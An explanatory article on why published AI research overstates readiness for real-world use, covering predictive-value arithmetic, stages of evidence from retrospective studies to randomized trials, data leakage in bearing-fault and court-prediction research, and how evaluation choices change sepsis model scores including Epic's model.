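# Why AI research overstates readiness for use in medicine, energy, law and engineering

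## What makes an AI system ready for use, and how few published systems are

Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, energy, law and engineering often report systems that match or beat human experts. Far fewer of those systems are used routinely where a mistake can injure a patient, cut off power or make someone lose a court case. This gap comes partly from how researchers test their systems and choose what to publish, and may also come from obstacles that have little to do with the AI itself, such as a hospital's budget or old software. Separating these causes first requires a working definition of "ready" and a way to judge how close a given system is to meeting it.

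### Safety-critical use and deployability

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes aircraft, nuclear reactors, power grid controls, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and diagnostic imaging among its examples. It does not list law, where a bad brief injures nobody physically, but much of the same reasoning applies because a client can lose money or liberty.

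The committee defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates for that use. The same aircraft faces a different limit in military service than when it carries airline passengers, and limits tend to change as a technology matures. The limit in commercial aviation is now very low. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal crash.

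An AI system is deployable when it is ready to do a stated job in a stated place, under routine conditions, with an acceptable rate of harmful failure. The same software may be deployable in a hospital for moving urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list but not for making diagnoses on its own. A system that has worked only with its developers nearby has not yet met the requirement for routine conditions.

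AI researchers and safety engineers accept very different failure rates. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh (2025) that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, while designers of safety-critical systems want errors on the order of one in a billion. The comparison is a little unfair to machine learning, because the stricter figure applies to a finished system, which can contain backups. A component that errs 3% of the time can be part of a safe system if something else catches its errors. But most papers report on the component and include little about the backups.

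### What the usual performance figures mean

When a system raises an alarm for patients it classes as ill, its sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alarm, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who do not. But a nurse who hears the alarm wants to know how likely this patient is to be ill. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the illness is.

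Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. On a balanced test set of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, the system raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 80% of its alarms are right. Now move it to a hospital where 7% of 1,000 patients are ill. It catches 56 of the 70 ill patients and misses 14. It also raises an alarm for a fifth of the 930 healthy patients, which makes 186 false alarms. Of 242 alarms in all, 56 are correct, or about 23%. In general,

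positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. To get back to 80% correct alarms in this hospital without losing any sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false alarms from 186 to 14, which means a specificity of about 98.5%. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide here. A device that never raised an alarm would be right about 93% of these patients, against 80% for the system.

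Many papers lead with another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it always compares one ill patient with one healthy one, prevalence doesn't affect it, and it can be identical on a balanced test set and in a hospital where few patients are ill. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but staff can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect. The AUROC also averages performance over every possible alarm threshold, while a hospital has to pick one.

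The choice of threshold can greatly change what share of a model's alerts are correct. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a model designed to detect blood samples carrying the wrong patient's label. In a simulation where such mix-ups were rare, as they are in practice, the model's positive predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 depending on the threshold. At 0.01, laboratory staff would investigate 99 false alarms for every real mix-up.

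### The stages of evidence

Evidence about a system usually builds up in a rough order, starting with old records and ending with daily use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, describes a typical six-step version.

Nearly every system is first tested in a retrospective study, which uses records collected before the study and does not let the system affect any decisions. Such a study is inexpensive, harms nobody, and can show that the data contain a useful pattern. A system that fails this test rarely deserves further work. Success is harder to interpret because old records are tidier than conditions in a working hospital. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on assessing clinical AI, cites time pressure, interruptions and missing patient information as reasons why results on stored data can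 substantially overestimate reliability.

External validation repeats the test on data from a site or population that played no part in building the system, to find out whether the pattern it learned holds there too. In an engineering example recounted by the National Academies committee, researchers trained a drone by trial and error until it beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track. Passing an external validation is good evidence that a system will work at the second site, but weaker evidence that it will work at a third. Most external validations also use stored records, so they do not test whether live data will arrive on time and in the right format.

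In a silent trial, a system runs live on real cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide. Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, but because the output was hidden, the errors did not affect any infant's care. The team traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

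Silent trials vary a great deal in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true on site. Even a careful silent trial cannot directly establish whether the system saves time or changes a decision, because nobody sees the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes this point about software for reading tissue samples.

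In a pilot, clinicians see the system's output, so researchers can watch how often they override it, whether they start to accept its answers without thinking (automation bias), and how it affects the rest of their work. The counterpart in energy and engineering is a field demonstration, in which the system controls or advises a real installation, such as a building's heating and cooling, for a limited time. Pilots are good at exposing practical problems but provide weaker evidence of benefit. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether the system caused an improvement, and sites that volunteer may be keener and better staffed than average.

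A randomized trial supplies the comparison group by assigning the system to patients or wards at random, so a difference in outcomes can fairly be attributed to the system. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, had counted 86 such trials by 2024, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. That is encouraging, although failed trials may be less likely to be published. A trial also tests only one version of a system, against the usual care at the participating sites. A trial with 2,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

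Only sustained operation can show whether a system keeps working. Suppose a model learns that doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital then starts ordering the test more widely, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, and the model's predictions get worse even though the software hasn't changed. Someone has to notice the decline and correct the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of what happens to clinical models after launch, found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt or retire them.

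Systems do not have to pass through these stages in order, or at all. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers several commercial products that read eye scans. One has been tested in a randomized trial, the best published evidence for others is retrospective, and the reviewers found no published evidence for another. Being on the market is therefore weak evidence that a product is ready for use.

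### How many published systems reach each stage

*A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered 390 studies of clinical AI models that learn from labeled examples to predict a diagnosis or a patient's future course, using at least two pieces of information about the patient. In February 2026 the City University of New York's public health school announced the review's finding that 98% of the models were still in the research phase and only 2% had reached real-world care. Of the models, 12% followed established reporting or development standards. About 27% of the studies included external validation, and 9% mentioned any plan for updating the model later.

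The 2% is best read as the share of papers from March 2020 to December 2021 that described a system already in production, although the announcement reads like a description of the present. The studies predate the current generation of large language models. A model that was in research when its paper appeared in 2021 would stay in the 98% even if it went into service two years later. Otokiti and colleagues also left out 80 studies of proprietary systems whose developers did not disclose their methods, and commercial systems are the ones most likely to be in use. The paper's own tallies, 388 models in research and 8 in production, add up to 396 rather than 390, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

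In a larger and more recent review, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) found 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024 on AI for adult intensive care patients. They graded each study on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA's.

| Readiness level | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a working prototype (levels 1–4) | 936 | 74% |
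| External validation (level 5) | 302 | 24% |
| Live, with output hidden from staff (level 6) | 5 | 0.4% |
| Feasibility in the workflow (level 7) | 5 | 0.4% |
| Effectiveness in the clinic (level 8) | 15 | 1.2% |
| Integrated in routine practice (level 9) | 0 | 0% |

External validation rose from 14% of studies in 2020 to 34% in 2024, while the share of studies that put a model into a clinical setting rose only from 1% to 3%. None of the 30 studies of generative AI did so. *From assistant to collaborator* (2026), a newer review of AI in kidney failure, suggests that the pattern persists in at least one other specialty. It reports that 26.5% of one group of 83 studies included external validation and that none made prospective testing part of its main design.

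In the intensive care review, about a third of the studies at level 5 or below tried to predict which patients would die, but none of the 25 studies in clinical settings did. More than half of those 25 analyzed images or video, compared with under 5% of the earlier-stage studies. A plausible explanation is that doctors cannot work out what to do next from a predicted risk of death, however accurate, whereas a measurement from an ultrasound image is useful in a task that somebody already performs. If so, many of the earlier-stage models had no stated use from the start.

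Berkhout and colleagues counted studies rather than following individual systems from one stage to the next. Ten papers on rival prototypes for one task all count at the bottom of the scale, even if the best prototype later succeeds. A hospital that runs a system without trouble also has little reason to write a paper about it. The zero at level 9 therefore does not mean that no intensive care unit uses AI.

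Counts of published papers can understate actual use, as research on older, simpler tools shows. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed 109 papers that had introduced conventional statistical models, not AI. Later publications externally validated 17% of the models and assessed the practical impact of just one. This record suggested that hardly any had reached the clinic, but when the team asked the original researchers, 34 replied and 17 said that clinicians had used their model. If those reports are accurate, at least 16% of the 109 models were used, even if none of the 75 without a reply were. Only 4 of the 17 had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study. Sparse testing is therefore not unique to AI, and a field with few published trials may still have a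 fair amount of untested use.

All of these counts concern medicine, and it would be rash to carry the percentages over to power grids or law firms.

### Why the count is low

Even allowing for undercounting, few published systems seem to reach routine use, and there are at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that the systems are not good enough. A model with accurately reported sensitivity and specificity of 80% may be respectable research and still be useless in a hospital where three in four of its alarms would be false.

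Alternatively, the papers may overstate how well the systems perform, and the weakness appears when somebody tries to use them. Berkhout and colleagues found reason to suspect this when they applied a standard tool for judging prediction studies. They rated 53% of the studies that developed a model at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers had analyzed their data, and only 11% at low risk. Most of the rest were reported too unclearly to judge. However, a high risk of bias does not prove that a particular result is wrong, and the rating does not estimate how much performance would drop.

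Another possibility is that good systems exist but something blocks their use. The same reviewers name cumbersome legislation, poor fit with clinical workflow, weak business cases and scarce funding, most of which goes to building new models rather than installing existing ones. Hospitals and companies may also worry about who is liable when a system errs. The high share of randomized trials with positive results somewhat supports this explanation, since it suggests that at least some systems help patients under test conditions.

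Each of these explanations predicts many papers and few working systems, so choosing between them takes evidence beyond the count. If published results are inflated, they should shrink when independent teams repeat the tests under stricter conditions. If good systems face barriers, some should have passed both a silent trial and a randomized trial and then gone unused. If the systems are too weak, even their developers' own figures should fall short once someone recalculates them for a realistic number of ill patients.

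The explanations can also be hard to tell apart within a single project. When the kidney model's AUROC dropped to 0.50, an observer could reasonably have blamed a bad model or a paper that overstated its results. But part of the fix was handling a changed image format, which hospitals usually treat as an integration problem.

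## Test data that contain the answer

A paper can report its calculations honestly and still overstate how well a system works if the test data contain clues that will be missing in real use. Researchers call this data leakage. It is one of the better-documented reasons why published results turn out to be too optimistic, because outsiders can sometimes find the clue, remove it and run the test again.

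### How the answer gets in

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study of a model meant to identify patients with high blood pressure. The model's inputs included whether each patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Patients usually take these drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed them. Training pushes a model to rely on whatever best predicts the recorded outcome, so the prescription gets a lot of weight. The model then scores high when the researchers test it on other patients from the same records, where the prescriptions are just as informative.

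In a clinic, an undiagnosed patient has no prescription yet, so the model lacks its best predictor. It may even treat the missing prescription as a sign of good health, which could make it worse than a model that had never used prescriptions. If the patient already takes the drugs, the doctor does not need a prediction.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, divide leakage into eight types.

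| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the records it learned from |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values, or add copies of rare cases, before separating training and test data |
| Joint selection of inputs | They choose the model's inputs by checking what predicts the outcome in all the data, including the test set |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
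| Illegitimate inputs | An input stands in for the outcome, like the blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from records that are later than some of those in the test |
| Non-independence | Training and test records come from the same patient or machine |
| Sampling bias | The test set omits difficult cases, or comes from one place when the claim is about many |

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because, like other forms of leakage, it raises the score above what users would get. Earlier work did not count it, and sampling bias is a somewhat different problem. In a study of autism diagnosis, for example, leaving out borderline cases makes the test easier but doesn't give the model the answers.

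Their count of affected papers has changed between versions. The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 papers in 17 fields, and the journal version of August 2023 listed 294 in the same number of fields. The project's Princeton University web page, which has the same title as the preprint, listed 648 papers in 30 fields after an update in May 2024. The initial drop probably reflects stricter counting. For example, the preprint included all 62 papers from one radiology review, while the web page includes 16.

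These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which somebody had already found errors. They regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. When they checked the code in research on predicting civil wars, they found leakage in 4 of 12 papers. All four had reported that complex machine learning clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once the two researchers corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that authors answer 21 questions about possible leakage. The later REFORMS checklist uses the same idea.

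### The same machine part in training and test

Research on ball bearings gives an unusually clear measure of how far flawed papers' scores would fall in a fair test. Bearings support the rotating shafts in motors and pumps, and a damaged one changes how the machine vibrates. Many papers report models that detect this damage from vibration recordings with close to 100% accuracy.

The public datasets behind these papers contain many recordings but few physical bearings. If researchers split the recordings at random or by machine load, recordings of the same bearing end up in both the training and test data. Each bearing has its own vibration patterns unrelated to damage, so a model can learn to recognize a particular bearing and repeat its label. This is useless in a factory, where maintenance staff replace bearings and the model has to assess bearings that were not in its training data.

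Earlier researchers re-split the data so that no bearing appeared in both the training and test sets, and accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. But their models also trained on fewer bearings, which may have caused some of the drop. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. The table gives the average AUROC for a neural network that took the raw vibration signal as input.

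| Dataset | Only unseen bearings | Test includes training bearings under new conditions | Test uses later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Ottawa | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the Case Western Reserve data, the most widely used of the three, the same model looks perfect or only modestly better than guessing, depending on which recordings it is tested on. The 0.63 understates how well the method can work, because the experiment's design left only three recordings to train each model. In separate tests with more training data and no shared bearings, the best AUROC was 0.85 on Case Western Reserve, 0.80 on Paderborn and 0.93 on Ottawa. These models can detect faults to some extent, but much less well than most papers report.

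Leakage can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. In the fairer test on Case Western Reserve, a random forest (an older technique that combines many decision trees) scored 0.85, while the best neural network scored 0.75. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have made neural networks look better than other methods in this field, because neural networks are good at memorizing individual bearings. They support this with a simulation in which the real signs of damage allowed at most 90.3% accuracy, yet leaky tests produced scores above that limit. The model with more capacity to memorize scored higher than the other on the leaky test, but usually scored lower when the bearings were new.

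Specialists know the problem well, but it is still common. An earlier audit found it in 40 of 41 papers that used the Case Western Reserve data. Vieira and colleagues then examined 18 papers from 2025, including ten drawn at random from one journal. Eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one gave no details. All but one reported results of 97% or better. The Case Western Reserve data also make a clean test difficult, because they include only one setup in which both bearings are healthy. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any division of the recordings from that setup between training and test causes leakage.

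Sharing bearings between the training and test sets would be the right test if a company only ever used its model on the bearings in the training data, but the company would then need recordings of each bearing's faults before the bearing had developed them. A few studies of the Paderborn data do report excellent results with no shared bearings, including 98.3% accuracy in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce such results, and the reason for the disagreement remains unclear.

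### Predicting judgments from the judgments themselves

Law is the largest entry on Princeton University's list. Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 survey covered 171 papers on predicting court decisions, and the list records leakage in 156 of them (91%). Those 156 make up almost a quarter of the 648 papers on the list. Some studies trained models on cases later than the ones they predicted or had related cases in both the training and test sets, but the most distinctive problem is the text given to the models.

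Researchers often use published judgments to test whether models can predict verdicts, because claim forms and evidence are usually hard to get. But a judge writes the judgment after reaching a decision, largely to justify it. Even with the verdict deleted, the account of the facts still reflects what the judge believed and considered relevant. If the judge writes that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation, a model can predict who lost without any legal knowledge.

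Papers often use "prediction" for three different tasks. Identification means finding the outcome in a judgment that states it. Categorization means sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text. Forecasting means predicting a decision from material that existed before it was made, and it is the only one of the three that would help someone decide whether to sue. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) stresses that the available legal data determine which of these tasks a researcher can do. Medvedeva's doctoral dissertation, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, found that most existing systems cannot forecast.

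Performance fell when Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) tried to forecast judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from documents released before the judgments. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out that this may be because the earlier documents leave out text that reveals the outcome, but also because they can lack legitimate facts that the court learned later.

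*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on how well models can forecast the outcomes of lawsuits. The study covered 102,721 US civil cases and made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on the record by then. The researchers trained their model on the earliest 80% of cases, tested it on the rest, and compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. The model picked the correct one of three outcomes (plaintiff wins, plaintiff loses, or the parties settle) for 61% of filings. Always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45%.

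When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it was this confident for only about one filing in twenty. On average, forecasts for cases of a given length became no more certain as filings accumulated, which suggests that the confident forecasts don't simply come late, after a ruling has all but decided the case. An insurer or litigation funder might find these confident forecasts useful. The 61% isn't directly comparable with the higher figures in older papers, most of which leave out settlements and predict only which side won.

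### What happens when researchers remove the giveaways

Because documents written before a decision are scarce, some researchers try to remove the outcome from the judgments instead. Watson and colleagues did this in July 2026 with 13,253 decisions, covering 33,158 claims, from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A language model labeled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims as win, loss or other, and a human expert labeled the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments.

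The prediction models saw only a short description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, averaging about 80 words. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the outcome, but human annotators still found wording that revealed or hinted at the result in 289 of the test claims (26%). All but one of the standard models scored higher on those claims than on the others.

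Watson and colleagues then examined their best simple model, which made its predictions from 5,000 common three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a large language model, flagged 200 of these phrases that could plausibly reveal the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each outcome, then averages the results over the three outcomes.

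| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases available | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Legal experts reading the same short texts | about 51 |

AI beat legal experts at predicting tribunal decisions, but 4% of the phrases were enough to beat them too, which makes the result much less impressive. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would have left this out. Yet removing those phrases and retraining lowered performance by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that leakage inflates results in this field but doesn't invalidate the approach, since the models can still find useful patterns in cleaned text.

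That conclusion depends on whether DeepSeek flagged the right phrases, and a check gave only weak support for this. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each judged 30 of the phrases. They agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase was "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. A worker would know before the hearing that they were making such a claim, so some of the 56.07 may be legitimate prediction.

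The cleaning may also have missed a lot, since the other 4,800 phrases may carry much of the same information. Deleting phrases does not restore facts that the tribunal left out or undo its choice of which facts to emphasize. The result of 61.62 is therefore good evidence that the model did not depend on the 200 deleted phrases, but weak evidence that it could forecast a case from the claim form. Testing that would require the original forms from workers and employers, which remain largely inaccessible to researchers.

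### Working from evidence instead of the judge's facts

Before a trial, a lawyer has contracts, messages and witnesses that may contradict one another. The judge decides which to believe, and most systems that predict rulings start from the facts the judge settled on. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much those facts help, using 657 Chinese civil cases. It asked language models to predict whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each of the plaintiff's claims.

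GPT-4o correctly predicted the court's decision on 55.8% of the claims when it had the judge's facts, and on 50.7% when it had only the claims and the parties' evidence. The court fully supported 38.7% of claims, so a program that always predicted full support would have scored 38.7%. Without the judge's facts, GPT-4o lost about 30% of its advantage over that program. Claude 3.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 56.4% to 50.8%.

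Liu and colleagues also had each model first infer the facts from the evidence and then predict the judgment. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 51.5% and Claude 3.5's to 52.6%. Across four general-purpose models, the extra step recovered an average of 38.5% of the lost accuracy, and most of the gap remained for the two strongest. Two models specialized in law did poorly under every condition. These models are now old, and current ones may well be better at weighing conflicting evidence.

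The real gap could be wider than five points. Liu and colleagues had no access to the original case files, so they took their descriptions of the evidence from the published judgments. A lawyer preparing for trial starts with messier material than the models received, because a judge had already organized the evidence in those descriptions and the reviewers had dropped cases in which the judgment described it too vaguely.

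### When the model already knows the ruling

Answers can also leak through a large language model's training text, which may include the decision itself or news about it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) calls this temporal contamination. The model may still contain the answer even after a researcher removes every later document from the test.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to predict the result of a US appeal over social security benefits as of December 29, 2017, two months before the court ruled against the claimant. The model gave the claimant a 0% chance of winning. Despite a reminder of the cutoff date, all five factual claims in its reasoning described the court's later decision. When the researchers used a method that blocked court records from after the cutoff, the estimate rose to 15%, which is still a good forecast but less certain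 because it relies on what a lawyer could have known at the time.

Legal predictions in that study had less of this leakage on average than the other kinds, because most relied on precedents and procedural history from years earlier. The example shows what can go wrong but probably isn't typical. Some developers now train models only on text from before a fixed date, which addresses the problem more directly than instructing a model to ignore later information.

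### What these models can still do

Researchers sometimes defend court "prediction" as a way to study past decisions, which is fair for some of the work. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues built models to find eviction judgments and record their outcomes, which people had previously done by hand. The text is supposed to contain the outcome in this task, so a model that finds it there has done the task correctly. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) note that such information-processing tasks are relatively easy to evaluate, because they usually have a clear right answer and the model has the material it needs.

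Tools like this could help scholars count outcomes across thousands of judgments, or look for courts that treat similar claims differently. The right test is whether the software's results match a careful human reader's, and whether its mistakes affect both sides equally. If it missed more of the tenants' victories than the landlords', the statistics would be biased even if overall accuracy were high.

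The defense is weaker when researchers use the same models to explain why courts decide as they do. A phrase that predicts a loss may reflect how judges write up losing cases more than which facts persuaded them. Published judgments also omit disputes that settled, which made up 34% of the cases that Lera and colleagues collected. A lawyer could reasonably use such a tool to find how often local courts had granted evictions, and start from that rate when advising a tenant. Before claiming that the software can predict which tenants will win, its developers would have to test it on cases that courts have not yet decided.

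## How the choice of time window, metric and hospital changes a result

Even when the test data contain no leaked answers, researchers must choose which predictions to count, how to score them and whose patients to include, and each choice can change the result a great deal. Research on sepsis gives some of the clearest evidence, because several teams have scored the same model in different ways.

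Doctors want early warning of sepsis because its first symptoms are vague and prompt treatment saves lives. A typical model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to produce a new risk score every 15 minutes to an hour. At one score every 15 minutes, a four-day stay produces 384 scores. Researchers have to decide which of those scores to use before they can calculate an AUROC.

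### Three ways to count the predictions

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, compared the three usual methods of evaluating sepsis prediction models. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, from a set time before sepsis began, such as six hours. It shows how far ahead a model can detect sepsis. But ward staff couldn't identify that score in practice, because they don't know when sepsis will begin.

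Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers have to assign one. If they use the end of the stay, they compare patients about to become gravely ill with patients about to go home, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. Some researchers avoid this with onset matching. They pair each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen patient who developed it, and examine both after the same number of hours in the unit.

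Peak-score evaluation takes the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began or the record ended. It imitates a system that sounds one alarm per patient, the first time the score crosses a threshold. The weakness is that longer stays produce higher peaks by chance alone. Suppose a stable patient's score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it crosses at least once in n hours is

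1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 21% after one day and 82% after seven, although the patient is no sicker. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is weaker in practice. It can push the AUROC either way. If patients without sepsis have the longer records, their peaks rise and the model looks worse. If they go home early, the model looks better.

Continuous evaluation counts every score. With a six-hour horizon, a score should be high if sepsis begins within the next six hours and low otherwise, including earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Do and colleagues consider this the closest to clinical practice, since a nurse who gets an alarm needs to know whether to respond to that alarm.

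### The same model on American and German patients

Do and colleagues took a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of US intensive care patients, and ran it unchanged on 40,132 intensive care admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the Berlin admissions. With continuous evaluation and a six-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.84 on US patients who were not in the training data and 0.67 in Berlin. Switching to a fixed horizon lowered the Berlin AUROC to 0.61. Peak-score evaluation in Berlin gave about the same result as continuous evaluation.

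No method consistently gave the highest score. Fixed-horizon evaluation scored slightly higher than continuous evaluation on the US data but clearly lower on the Berlin data. Onset matching cut the US fixed-horizon result by 0.14 but barely changed the Berlin one. It raised Berlin's peak-score result by 0.08, which Do and colleagues attribute to the longer records of patients without sepsis. Readers therefore can't adjust a paper's result by a standard amount to account for its method.

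Even the drop in performance from moving to Berlin depends on the evaluation method. Under continuous evaluation, it was 0.17 without onset matching and 0.11 with it. The method can also change which model performs better. The neural network outperformed logistic regression in most comparisons, but did worse in Berlin under a fixed horizon without onset matching.

The score also depends on how far ahead the model must predict. On the US data, the fixed-horizon AUROC reached 0.92 when the model had to predict only one hour ahead. A developer can therefore get a better score by giving doctors less time to act. The researchers also tested horizons of up to 100 hours, which are too long to be useful, to check what the model had learned. At those horizons, performance fell toward chance in Berlin but stayed well above chance on the US data. A model that appears to predict sepsis four days ahead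 has probably learned to recognize very ill patients in general, or the habits of one hospital.

Some of the drop in performance in Berlin may come from wrong labels rather than the model. The Berlin data did not include the laboratory cultures that normally help to establish an infection, so the researchers assumed an infection whenever a patient received antibiotics for at least three days. This rule may have mislabeled some patients, and a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

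Alarm counts show the consequences for staff more clearly than AUROC does. Do and colleagues set the threshold to give 80% sensitivity and muted each patient's alarms for four hours after every alert. Each patient without sepsis then set off an average of 0.06 alarms per hour in the US data and 0.14 in the Berlin data. Twenty such patients would set off about 29 false alarms a day at the US rate and 67 at the Berlin rate.

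### When a model scores worse than silence

*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 studies of real-time sepsis prediction. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions made six hours before onset and 0.861 for those made 12 hours before. It fell to 0.783 when researchers tested models on outside data and counted predictions from the whole stay. Only 54.9% of the studies tested the whole stay and reported both kinds of metric that the reviewers wanted, one for how well the model ranks patients and one for the results of its alarms.

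These medians come from different sets of studies, so the difference of 0.103 does not measure how much a typical model's score would fall. It also combines the effects of changing the time window and changing the hospital. The Berlin study is better evidence about the cause because it kept the model the same, but it covers only two datasets.

The same review found a much more dramatic fall in the utility score, from a median of 0.381 in internal tests to −0.164 in external ones. The score comes from a public competition held in 2019, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, whose organizers wanted to reward useful timing and penalize false alarms. For each hour of a stay, the model either raises an alarm or stays silent. An alarm earns points between 12 hours before sepsis begins and three hours after, with a maximum of 1 point at six hours before. Silence near the onset costs up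 to 2 points an hour. An alarm for a patient without sepsis, or one that comes far too early, costs 0.05 points. The organizers then put the total on a common scale:

utility = (model's points − points for permanent silence) / (points for the best possible alarms − points for permanent silence)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never raises an alarm scores 0. A negative score means that the penalties for false and badly timed alarms outweigh the credit for useful ones, so by this measure the hospital would do better to switch the system off. The median external result was −0.164, so at least half of the external results were below zero.

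The AUROC can still be fairly good in the same test because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model scores every patient at a new hospital ten points higher than a similar patient at the old one, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many more healthy patients cross the alarm threshold. Something like this may have happened in the competition. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, note that the AUROC fell only mildly at a hospital the entrants had not seen, while the utility score there was worse than it would have been with no predictions.

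A negative utility score is a strong warning, but it does not prove that a system would harm patients. The penalty of 0.05 reflects the organizers' judgment of how bad a false alarm is. A hospital where a nurse can dismiss an alarm in seconds might reasonably choose a smaller penalty, and the same model could then score above zero. A hospital that gives antibiotics after every alarm should choose a larger penalty.

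### Epic's first sepsis model

The best-known dispute over these choices concerns a sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic's electronic records serve 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive, who is quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model, for which the company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

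In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and got an AUROC of 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. The outlet also wrote that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a common misreading of the AUROC.

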